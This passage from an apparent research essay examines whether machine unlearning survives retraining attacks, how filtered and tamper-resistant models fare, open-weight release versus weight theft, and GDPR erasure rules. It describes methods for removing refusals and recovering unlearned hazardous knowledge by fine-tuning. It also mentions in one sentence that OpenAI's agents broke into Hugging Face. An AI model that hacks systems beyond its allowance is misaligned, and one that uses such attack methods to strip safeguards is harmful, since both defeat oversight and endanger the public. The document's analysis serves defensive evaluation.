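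This casts doubt on benchmarks such as TOFU, which also use fine-tuning to teach a model invented facts. A method that succeeds on TOFU may have reversed a superficial change and could still fail on facts from pretraining. One dataset is not enough to show how large the problem is, but it suggests that a company that fine-tuned a model on customer records has a better chance of removing them than the chatbot's provider has of removing the phone number, which the chatbot learned during pretraining.

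A method's purpose is also a poor predictor of its effect. Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by whether they are designed to remove knowledge or suppress it. They put gradient ascent and its variants in the first group, and RMU and training on incorrect answers in the second, but add that many methods in the first group may actually suppress knowledge. In the retraining tests, methods from both groups failed on facts from pretraining, and one from each succeeded on the birthdays.

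### A model that never learned the material

A model that was ignorant from the start is a useful comparison. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2026) trained several such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They tried to keep biology that could help someone make a weapon out of the training data, and used WMDP's biology questions to measure how well this worked.

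Their filter first searches each training document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and rejects those it labels dangerous. Classification used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

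The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more blocked terms. It discarded 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from the final stage. The researchers replaced the removed text, so all models trained on the same amount, about 550 billion tokens. They found no loss of general ability outside biology.

They then trained the filtered models on the hazardous papers to try to teach them the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text soon made circuit breaking ineffective but didn't improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology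 at all.

Wikipedia text can restore knowledge that is still in the weights, as it did for RMU in the tests by McKinney and colleagues. It can't supply what a filtered model never learned, so an attacker has to find documents containing the missing information.

The filtered models also supply the baseline that relearning tests lacked. If an unlearned model relearned a subject as slowly as a model that had never encountered it, that would be good evidence of removal. Models treated with circuit breaking relearned much faster than that.

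The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. By the common rule of six operations per weight per token, it needed about $10^{19}$ operations, which one high-end graphics card could do in less than a day. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more, but they think good training data would be the bottleneck. Creating WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

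Filtering does little when the attacker can put the missing information in the prompt. In a test of 1,000 questions about research abstracts, filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract before answering. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Filtering therefore protects well against an attacker who can't find the information, but much less against one who has the right papers and wants help understanding them.

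The experiments also used small models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and tested them with short questions about one subject. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking suppressed biology knowledge slightly better than filtering did.

### Earlier attempts to make unlearning last

Several groups have tried to build models that resist further training. RepNoise, for example, adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material. Deeb and Roger retrained a RepNoise model they got from its creators, trying many settings. With the best settings, it was as accurate as the original model after fine-tuning.

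*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method that simulates attacks while training the defence. TAR withstood a wide range of fine-tuning attacks in tests that included 26 in biology and 24 each in chemistry and computer security. But the results varied when the attacker trained only a small number of weights, or used some learning rates (step sizes) that the defence had not encountered. The paper concluded that TAR was sensitive to the attacks chosen for its training. This is a serious limitation because attackers choose their own settings, and fine-tuning only a small number of weights takes less compute and is very common.

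O'Brien and colleagues cite two later studies in which TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. They did not use TAR as a comparison, partly because it was resource-intensive and delicate. Across the literature, they found that attackers could consistently undo existing methods within several hundred fine-tuning steps.

Part of the problem is that researchers test their own defences, and do so in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that studies use different attacks, assumptions and measures, and that reproducible, realistic tests are lacking. It provides a common set of nine attacks and runs them on 21 open-weight models, including some with special defences. Results from before such common tests are hard to compare, and defences have usually scored worse in later tests than when first published.

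### Unlearning in the less obvious directions

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) take a more promising approach in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, starting with why knowledge returns so easily. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read the forget set and found that a few directions accounted for most of the variation in that activity. Unlearning mainly changed the model along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change.

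Their explanation is that dominant directions carry features that many texts share. An attacker who trains on some facts restores these features for the other facts too. The minor directions differ more from one text to another, so training on $T$ gives little information about how to restore them for $V$. With some simplifying assumptions, the researchers estimate that the share of the change reversed along direction $k$ after $n$ training steps is

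$$R_k \approx 1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,n),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance in that direction and $c$ is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time an attacker has reversed 90% of the change in the first, they have reversed only 2.3% in the second, and would need 100 times as many steps to reach 90% there. This formula alone would only show that recovery is slow. The researchers also argue that the training signals for minor directions largely cancel out across examples, so that even long training on related facts would not restore them.

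Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), excludes the dominant directions when measuring how much the model has forgotten, so the optimiser has to make its changes in other directions. The table shows results on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's retraining test. Each cell gives accuracy on the held-out facts before and after the attack. "MLP Breaking" disrupts the layers thought to store facts, and CIR is an earlier technique that removes common patterns from the unlearning updates. SAM searches for weights at which small changes make little difference.

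| Method | WMDP computer security (%) | WMDP biology (%) | Years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| The same with SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 36.9 |
| The same with MCU instead of SAM | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

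RMU fails again, but the last three rows differ sharply from the earlier results. After the attack on biology, the MCU model was barely better than guessing. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than two points on every dataset, while RMU's fell by 8 to 20. The unlearned facts came from pretraining, so the objection to TOFU doesn't apply. Adding MCU also reduced recovery on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, though in some cases only slightly.

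MCU accounts for only part of the improvement. Adding it to RMU without CIR lowered the post-attack score on computer security only from 54.6% to 53.9%. SAM did better than MCU on computer security when each was combined with CIR. The test sets were also small, with 203 questions on computer security and 144 on biology. The researchers held out a fifth of each, so the biology result depends on about 29 questions. The large gap between these methods and RMU is much easier to trust than the differences of a few points among them.

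Xiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how the method works and uses the original model to restore the unlearned model's internal activity. With MCU, accuracy after this attack reached 28.7% on computer security and 28.0% on biology. The attack is a useful stress test but not a realistic threat, since an attacker who has the original model has no reason to repair the unlearned one.

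The tests did not include jailbreaks or quantization, which rounds the weights to make a model smaller and can accidentally bring suppressed knowledge back. The retraining attack trained many times on the same data, but used only short statements and questions from the forget set. That is much narrower than the 300 million tokens of scientific text used against the filtered models. An attacker with many related papers might restore directions that a few hundred sentences do not.

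### Sealing off the gradient

Li and colleagues try to reduce $\Pi g$, the part of the attacker's gradient that affects the forbidden ability. Language models contain many small units called gates, which let a signal through when their input is high and nearly block it when the input is strongly negative. A blocked gate has a slope close to zero, so training barely changes the weights that feed it. The developer trains a disposable copy of the model on forbidden material to see which gates this opens, then pushes those gates in the original model towards the blocked state, while suppressing forbidden answers and preserving others.

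On WMDP, the researchers attacked Zephyr-7B with hazardous documents that the defence had not used. After 125 training steps, the sealed model scored 34.13% on biology, compared with 65.36% for the undefended model. RMU scored almost the same as the sealed model in this test, at 34.83%, yet McKinney and colleagues restored nearly all of the lost biology accuracy to an RMU version of Zephyr-7B in 200 steps. The attack on the sealed model was therefore probably too weak to show whether sealing is durable.

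On TOFU, the researchers used sealing to try to stop an attacker from teaching a model about authors it had never seen. In the attacks reported here, the attacker used different facts about those authors from the ones the defender had used. The researchers recorded the highest extraction strength the attacker reached while the model kept at least 90% of its general usefulness. Sealing reduced this from 50.08% to 27.87% for the smallest Llama model, which has a billion parameters, but made almost no difference for Qwen3.5-9B (98.53% before and 98.39% after). For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figure was higher with sealing (86.17%) than without it (53.68%).

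The method ranked first or second among the defences in 34 of 36 comparisons on TOFU, but a high rank is little evidence of protection when all the defences fail. The method slowed some attacks. When the defender had the attacker's exact data, Qwen3.5-9B reached only 45.08% after five passes through that data, instead of 90.92%. But the highest score reached while the model was still useful was 96.11%.

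The researchers tested only fine-tuning of all the weights. For each TOFU model, they chose a learning rate that suited the undefended version and used it against every defence. A real attacker would adjust the rate to the model they had. In the two-weight example, this adjustment cancelled the whole benefit of a smaller gradient, and Deeb and Roger defeated RepNoise the same way. Sealing may survive a better attack, but these experiments don't show that.

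### What a higher cost is worth

The argument addresses a real need, because filters do nothing against someone who holds the weights. But its fourth step is false for most properly tested unlearning methods, which make knowledge from pretraining harder to access but leave most of it in the model. The recent work on minor directions is the best evidence that unlearning can do more, but people who didn't design the defence need to confirm it.

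Unlearning could still be useful without removing knowledge. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that removal is more than safety strictly requires, since it may be enough to make information hard enough to get. Anyone who can run the original model can ask it for the phone number, but after unlearning they at least have to train the model first, and some people won't have the skill or patience.

How much this is worth depends on the attackers. If recovering the knowledge costs $C$, unlearning stops attackers who are willing to spend only $B<C$. A day's training might deter someone merely curious about a neighbour's phone number, but it would hardly deter someone who had already paid to steal the model or equip a laboratory. Raising the cost of recovery above the price of getting the information elsewhere adds no protection. If a data broker sells the number for $20, it makes no difference whether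 recovering it from the model costs $100 or $1,000. And if one attacker restores the knowledge and shares the new weights, everyone else can simply download them.

To justify unlearning on these grounds, a developer has to measure $C$. The number of training steps is a poor measure, because extra steps are cheap once an attacker has the equipment and the code. A better one would add up computing, data and expert labour for the cheapest attack that works. One could then compare the unlearned model with a similar model that never learned the material:

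$$\text{durability} = \frac{C_{\text{unlearned}}}{C_{\text{never learned}}}.$$

A value near zero would mean that unlearning had made the knowledge only slightly harder to recover, while a value near one would mean that the attacker had almost no advantage over someone starting with a model that never learned it. Both values of the attacker's effort should be measured at the same accuracy, on facts that the attacker didn't supply, and with the model still generally useful.

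The test attacks have to include fine-tuning on harmless text as well as on hazardous documents, because free text such as Wikipedia can undo RMU and circuit breaking. Expensive hazardous data is an obstacle only when the attacker has to teach the model the subject, as with a filtered model. The testers also have to adjust their settings for each defence and try the cheaper kinds of fine-tuning, because a single fixed attack can make $C$ look much higher than it is.

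No study of the methods above reports such a figure. O'Brien and colleagues come closest because they ran the same attack on filtered models and models with circuit breaking, but they measured it in steps and tokens, not money. A good next experiment would be to repeat their attack on a model unlearned with CIR and MCU. If that model resisted for close to 10,000 steps, there would be a strong case that unlearning is worth using against someone who holds the weights.

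## Open release and weight theft as separate risks

A developer can lose control of a model's weights by publishing them or by having them stolen. In both cases, outsiders can run the model without the provider's filters, and nobody can recall the copies. Only publication is the developer's choice, however. Some companies license copies that customers run on their own servers (on-premises copies), which fall between publication and theft.

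| | Open release | Licensed on-premises copy | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an outsider gets the weights | Certain | Certain for the customer, uncertain for others | Uncertain |
| Who gets them | Anyone | A known organisation | A capable thief, then anyone if the thief leaks them |
| Timing | Chosen | Chosen | Unforeseen |
| What the developer can do | Withhold the weights beforehand | Choose customers, enforce a contract | Improve security beforehand |

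*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how people can copy, retrain, host and redistribute a model after its release without the developer knowing. The developer can take down the download page and publish a corrected version, but can't make anyone delete the old one.

The developer also loses the ability to respond to misuse. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic could do this partly because it runs the model itself.

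### Removal before and after release

Suppose a developer publishes a chatbot's weights in January, and in March a person asks the developer to remove their phone number. The developer unlearns the number and publishes a new version in April. Anyone who downloaded the January version still has the number, even if the unlearning worked perfectly.

Thaker and colleagues use this kind of case to question the purpose of unlearning for privacy. If a model trained on the sensitive data is already public, later unlearning can't withdraw the data. They conclude that unlearning is only meaningful for such requests if the weights have stayed private and people use the model through an API. But with API access, what matters is the model's outputs, and a filter may protect those as well as unlearning does.

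The view that unlearning matters mainly for open weights still holds if the unlearning happens before release. If the person had asked in December, the developer could have removed the number from the model before anyone downloaded it, which no filter could have done. Thaker and colleagues are right about models that are already public and models that stay behind an API, but their conclusion leaves out private models that the developer plans to release. For those models, unlearning is useful between the discovery of the unwanted knowledge and the first release, provided it survives the retraining attacks described earlier.

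Thaker and colleagues suggest that an earlier release may matter less when the aim is to limit harmful knowledge, because companies that build products on a model have reasons to update it, both to protect their users and possibly to avoid liability. This is plausible for a company whose chatbot might give dangerous advice by accident. But someone who wants that advice will keep the earlier version, so these incentives don't prevent deliberate misuse.

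### OpenAI's tests before releasing gpt-oss

A developer can't correct a release afterwards, so it has to test beforehand what other people could turn the model into. OpenAI did this before it published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe retraining the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it. Earlier releases often came with refusal rates for unsafe requests, which reveal little about a model that attackers can retrain.

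They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is much stronger than the one in most unlearning experiments.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for answering unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on general tests held up. They then trained the model to research biology questions with a web browser. The training data included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, as well as laboratory protocols with errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted for gpt-oss to find.

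Refusals reveal little about an open model. On one test of biological threat knowledge, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the hostile training the model scored above human experts. It still fell short of experts at debugging protocols, even with extra practice.

OpenAI compared the retrained model with a version of o3 that had no refusals. The retrained model was one point better than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and worse on the other internal biology tests. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. The researchers also trained a version on hacking puzzles and concluded that it, too, was less capable than o3 overall.

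OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions behind the release decision. The first was whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach OpenAI's "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach this level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

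The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give those models the same hostile training. But "worst case" is too strong a name for the result, because OpenAI used the best training methods it had in 2025, and attackers can apply later methods to the same weights for as long as copies exist.

OpenAI had also tried to limit the model's biological knowledge by filtering hazardous material from the training data and roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets. To measure the effect of halving, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not reduced. The two performed about equally well on biology. This result does not show that filtering is useless, because halving some of the data is a much weaker measure than the strict filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested.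 But since OpenAI could not detect a benefit from reducing the data, the case for releasing gpt-oss depended on the model's limited abilities and on the competition. The same case would not work for a model that reached the High level after retraining.

### From Meta's app to open weights

Meta faced this harder case in 2026. In April, it assessed its new model, Muse Spark, for use in its own assistant, Meta AI. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the model "high risk" for chemical and biological threats without safeguards, and "moderate or lower" with them. The safeguards included refusals, detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring of possible attackers. Meta later offered version 1.1 to outside developers through an API, according to the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*.

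On October 15, 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model* reports that the model received extra safety training to make it harder to misuse when it runs without outside guardrails. It can run on two linked Mac Studio computers, so an attacker doesn't need a data centre to use it.

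Meta's April rating does not establish that this release is safe. Meta's monitoring doesn't cover copies that other people run. Safety training stays in the weights, but OpenAI's experiment showed that a skilled attacker can train refusals away. The open version may also have different knowledge from the April model. Judging the release by OpenAI's method would require retraining the open version to be harmful and comparing the result with other open models.

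Many people will use Muse Spark Open through hosting companies instead of downloading it. They can only send queries, and the hosting company can filter both the queries and the answers. These filters may stop casual misuse, but anyone who is blocked can download the weights.

Meta did not publish its more advanced model, Muse Wonder. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as reasons for generally keeping its most advanced technology closed.

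### When other open models have the same knowledge

Removing knowledge from a model before release does little good if an attacker can get the same help from another open model. The usual way to account for this is to estimate the marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds to what is already possible. Let $V$ be the expected harm if the new model is available with its knowledge intact, and $v$ the expected harm without the new model. The release adds

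$$V - v,$$

and removing the knowledge can prevent at most that amount. If the best existing open model is just as useful to the attacker, the difference is zero.

Meta's April tests illustrate how much the answer depends on the comparison. The table shows scores on tests of obstacles an attacker would have to overcome. Meta does not name the three open models.

| Test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
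|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Muse Spark is better than model A only on chemical threats, although it looks like a large advance over models B and C. A is the right comparison because an attacker can choose any open model. Judging by these scores, removing biological knowledge from Muse Spark would protect against little that A did not already make possible, although a few benchmark scores can't measure all the help a model gives.

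An attacker can also combine models. If a developer removes dangerous facts from the open model that reasons best, the attacker could get the facts from a weaker open model and paste them into the stronger one's prompt. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested could use biology they lacked once it was in the prompt. Removal may therefore prevent much less than $V-v$, even when the new model is clearly the most capable.

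However, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that individually acceptable increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a substantial one. If each of ten releases made open models 3% more useful to attackers than the one before, they would end up 34% more useful. Comparing each model only with its latest competitor would miss the cumulative increase, so developers also need a fixed limit on what an open model may enable.

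Competitors can also soon weaken the evidence a developer has gathered. The opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. If those models contained dangerous knowledge that a developer had removed from its own model, the removal would have delayed the spread of that knowledge by only those weeks.

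The delay could be longer for a model well ahead of other open ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If a developer published one of the best closed models with its knowledge intact, attackers might get that knowledge up to a year earlier. Removing the knowledge before release would preserve the delay, which defenders could use to fix software or prepare for new threats.

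Withholding the whole model would be a more reliable safeguard, but it would also deny access to everyone who could use the model safely. CBS News reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used open models in its investigation because the safeguards on closed ones had blocked its attempts to reverse-engineer the attack. Durably removing biological knowledge would let a developer release a model that could still help with such work, but removing cybersecurity knowledge as well would defeat that purpose.

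### Copies on a customer's own servers

A bank or government agency may want to run a model on its own servers so that confidential documents never leave the building. The vendor can license it a copy with a filter installed. Ordinary employees can only send queries, so the filter protects against them as it would behind an API. Administrators can copy the weights or turn the filter off, unless technical protections prevent it.

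A vendor can encrypt the weights and allow only a protected part of the customer's processors to read them. This makes copying harder, but the customer physically controls the machines and has more time to look for a weakness than an ordinary API user. A contract can require the customer to keep the filter on, install updates and delete the model when the licence ends. The contract works best when the customer is honest and has a lot to lose, and it does not bind someone who steals the model from the customer.

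Model weights given to selected people have leaked before. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers its first LLaMA model, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy of a Mistral model. That copy carried a watermark, which can help identify the source of a leak but can't undo it.

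The number of customers matters because one leak is enough to expose the weights. If each customer independently has a 1% chance of losing its copy in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1% with one customer and 18% with 20.

Unlearning is well suited to licensed copies, since most customers don't need everything the model knows. A vendor knows before delivery that a bank doesn't need virology, so it could give the bank a version without that knowledge and give a vaccine laboratory the full one. If the bank's copy leaked, the virology would stay protected to the extent that the unlearning was durable.

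### What theft requires

A thief has to get the weights out of the developer's systems, and the developer can spend money to prevent this. In 2024, the research organisation RAND published a study of securing model weights that identified 38 ways to attack them. It defined five security levels, each intended to stop a stronger attacker:

| Security level | Attacker it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
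| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND's recommendations included keeping the weights on fewer, closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. RAND's security levels are useful for a threat model because "secure against theft" means little without specifying the attacker.

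The size of the weights makes them slower to steal. At one byte per parameter, a model as large as Muse Spark Open takes up 816 gigabytes. A thief who could send 100 megabytes per second would copy it in a little over two hours, but limiting outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second would stretch this to more than nine days and give monitoring more time to detect the theft. Such a limit would not keep a phone number from leaking, because a phone number is only a few bytes long. Anthropic introduced controls on outgoing traffic when it tightened its security in May 2025, although it did not design that standard to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

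Some incidents that sound like weight theft involve only query access. The contractors who obtained an Anthropic API key in 2026 could query models, but nobody took the weights. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a post from September 30, 2026 about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign. In distillation, people train another model on a model's answers without obtaining the original weights. The provider's filters still control which answers they can collect, so a filter can keep specific knowledge out of the distilled model, although it may not prevent people from copying general skills.

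The chance of theft is hard to estimate from public incidents. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a company may not notice a theft, and it may not announce one that it does notice. The thief may also keep the copy secret, as a state agency that wants an advantage over rivals has reason to do. A criminal may instead sell the model to many buyers or publish it, and publishing it has the same effect as an open release.

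Because the developer can't choose when a theft happens, it has to protect the weights in advance. Unlearning also has to cover every copy a thief might find. The developer may have kept the original model for vetted users or for research. Let $w$ be the chance that a thief who gets the unlearned model also gets the original, and $f$ the chance of recovering the knowledge from the unlearned model alone. The overall chance of failure is then

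$$w+(1-w)f.$$

If $f$ is 10% and $w$ is 50%, the result is 55%. A 50% chance of finding the original therefore halves the benefit of durable removal, from preventing 90% of failures to preventing 45%. The developer should delete originals it no longer needs and keep any others on separate systems.

### Comparing security with unlearning

The risk sum from the opening section shows when these measures are worth using. Suppose the chance of theft is 5% a year, and let $H$ be the harm if the thief recovers the knowledge. After a theft, a filter alone always fails. Suppose fragile unlearning fails 90% of the time and durable removal fails 10% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and the 10% figure is a target that current methods may not meet. They also assume that the thief can't find an older copy of the model.

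| Safeguard | Chance of failure once an attacker has the weights | Expected harm from theft in a year | Expected harm from open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 1.0 | $0.05H$ | $1.0H$ |
| Fragile unlearning | 0.9 | $0.045H$ | $0.9H$ |
| Durable removal | 0.1 | $0.005H$ | $0.1H$ |

The last column uses the same $H$ for comparison. In practice, a release reaches far more people than a theft that stays secret, but it may add little if other open models have the same knowledge. If those models already made 80% of the harm possible, the column's figures would fall to $0.2H$, $0.18H$ and $0.02H$. Fragile unlearning may also do worse than 90% after a release, because one restored copy can be shared with everyone else.

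For theft, fragile unlearning reduces the expected harm by only $0.005H$. Security that halved the chance of theft would reduce it by $0.025H$, five times as much. In general, better security multiplies the expected harm by $p'/p$, where $p$ is the chance of theft before the improvement and $p'$ the chance after it. Unlearning multiplies it by $f$. At equal cost, security is therefore the better purchase for this route when

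$$\frac{p'}{p} < f.$$

Better security reduces risk more than fragile unlearning does if it lowers the chance of theft from 5% to below 4.5%. It would have to lower the chance below 0.5% to do better than durable removal. A developer that can only afford fragile unlearning should usually improve its security first.

Security also protects everything in the weights, including dangerous knowledge that nobody has thought to remove. Unlearning covers only the chosen subject, but it may also help when a filter fails or an insider misuses the model. A developer should count those benefits separately before comparing costs.

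The case for removal is stronger when security can't stop the remaining thieves. Suppose criminals account for four percentage points of the 5% and a state agency for the remaining point. Security that stopped nine in ten criminal thefts but no state theft would reduce the total to 1.4%, and more spending on the same kind of security could remove at most another 0.4 points. Durable removal would also reduce the harm from state theft, although that harm may be small if the state has its own weapons scientists and doesn't pass the weights on.

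The risk of theft also grows over time. If the chance is 5% a year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one theft in five years is about 23%. A developer that plans to publish the model next month faces almost no theft risk before then, and a theft after publication adds no risk, so spending more on security for that model would bring little benefit. If the model's knowledge is too dangerous to publish and the developer can't remove it durably, the developer should keep the weights closed.

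## Personal data and copyright law

In the European Union, a person whose phone number a chatbot has memorised may have a legal right to have it erased. A songwriter whose lyrics the chatbot recites may be able to sue. Filtering the information out of every answer is enough to comply if the law regulates only disclosure, but not if it regulates holding the information, because the number and the lyrics are still in the weights.

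### The right to erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates storing personal data as well as disclosing it, because it defines both as processing. Article 17 lets people require a company to erase their data in certain circumstances, for example if the company processed it unlawfully or no longer needs it. People can also demand erasure after objecting to the processing, unless the company has overriding legitimate grounds to continue.

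For language models, the right to object matters most, because developers rarely have consent from the people whose details they collect from the web and usually rely on a "legitimate interest" under Article 6 of the GDPR. Article 21 lets a person object for reasons specific to their situation, such as harassing calls to a private number. The company has to weigh those reasons against its own, which makes the cost of changing a model legally relevant.

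Deleting the number from the training data is fairly simple if the developer still has the data and can find the number in it. The model is a harder case because regulators have disagreed about whether weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. On that view, people have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model, so a filter could fully satisfy an erasure request.

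The retraining experiments make that view hard to defend as a general rule. Deeb and Roger recovered facts from unlearned models without supplying those facts, so the weights must have held them in some usable form. If a model can recite a phone number, its weights hold that number in the same sense.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, considered when a model counts as anonymous. The Board left those authorities to assess claims of anonymity case by case (EDPB, 2025, official French text).

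In *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), France's data protection authority, the CNIL, explains how to determine whether a model is anonymous. A model designed to provide information about people in its training data contains personal data. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is highly unlikely that someone could identify the people in that data from the model's parameters or extract their data by querying it.

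The first of these conditions assumes an attacker who holds the weights, while the second covers a user of a closed API. A filter can help only with the second. Keeping the weights private doesn't let the provider avoid the first, because the assessment must consider third parties who should not have had access, such as thieves. CNIL accepts that restricting access makes identification less likely, but not that it automatically makes the likelihood insignificant.

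The test covers only means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the current state of the technology. Unlearning could therefore qualify if it makes recovery very difficult, but most current methods probably would not, because a short training run can undo them.

Under CNIL's (2025) decision tree, a provider whose model is not anonymous can either comply with the GDPR for the model or enclose the model in a system with safeguards. If the safeguards are strong enough, using the system may fall outside the GDPR even though the model inside it does not. A company that queries the chatbot through an API might then not be processing the phone number, even though the provider that holds the weights still is.

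The safeguards can include filters on the model's outputs, but the CNIL also requires that no user, even a malicious one, can access the model directly or recover it by means they are reasonably likely to use. The provider must always test the system with attacks, and its documentation may need to address known ways around output filters. If someone later extracts personal data, the provider may have to report a breach within 72 hours. In serious cases, the CNIL may require the provider to retrain or withdraw the model.

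### Search results as a precedent

European law has accepted suppression before. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people can require a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name, even if the linked page lawfully stays online.

On September 24, 2019, the court decided two more cases about this right. In *Google v CNIL*, it ruled that EU law required Google to remove the links from the versions of its search engine for EU countries, but not from every version worldwide. Where necessary, Google also had to take measures that prevented, or at least seriously discouraged, people in the EU from reaching the links by searching for the person's name. *GC and Others v CNIL* concerned sensitive data such as religious beliefs. The court held that the GDPR's restrictions on such data apply to search engines, but that an operator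 can meet them by examining links when someone asks for their removal, instead of checking every page in advance.

With an output filter, the information likewise still exists, and the operator hides it from certain queries. An imperfect filter could also meet the "seriously discourage" standard, since a determined person could get around Google's measures by searching from outside the EU or using different words.

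The comparison is limited because Google and the publisher of the page are separate parties with separate rights. A newspaper may have good reason to keep an article even if Google has no good reason to show it in searches for a person's name. The chatbot's provider, however, both holds the phone number and discloses it, and removing the number from the model's weights would not affect any newspaper's article. The rulings therefore support filters as a remedy for disclosure, but they do not establish that the provider may keep the number.

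### From retraining to filters in French guidance

The CNIL has changed its advice on this point. In July 2024, its *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* recommended that companies consider retraining whenever it was not disproportionate to their own rights, particularly their freedom to conduct a business. Whether it was disproportionate would mainly depend on how sensitive the data was and what might happen if the model revealed it. The guidance did not offer output filters as an alternative.

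The later version, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (CNIL, 2026; English text dated January 5, 2026), still describes retraining as the most effective method, because it erases or corrects the data within the model. Where retraining is temporarily or permanently disproportionate, the CNIL recommends measures such as output filters, provided that the company shows they are "sufficiently effective and robust (i.e. they cannot be circumvented)".

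Two of the CNIL's examples show how it would weigh the costs. In one, a politician or other public figure asks to be erased from a large language model that properly informs users about such people's public roles. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining would be very expensive. In the other, a model for insurance companies reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, and the developer must in principle propose a solution. The private phone number is closer to the insurance case, since the public has no need to know it and its owner may be harmed if it spreads.

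Filters are also useful while people wait for the next training run. Companies normally have one month to respond to a request, and can extend this by two months if the work is complex. CNIL lets them retrain periodically to handle several requests together, and use filters until then. Suppose a provider retrains once a year and requests arrive evenly through the year. Even with the full three months, only a quarter of the requests would arrive within three months of the next run, so the other three quarters would need a filter.

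Read literally, the phrase "cannot be circumvented" could rule out almost every filter, since testers have found a way past even Anthropic's classifiers. It would be more workable to borrow the anonymity test and require only that people cannot get past the filter by means they are reasonably likely to use. The CNIL's text doesn't specify which reading applies. On either reading, a provider that has tested its filter only with direct questions has not shown that it meets the standard.

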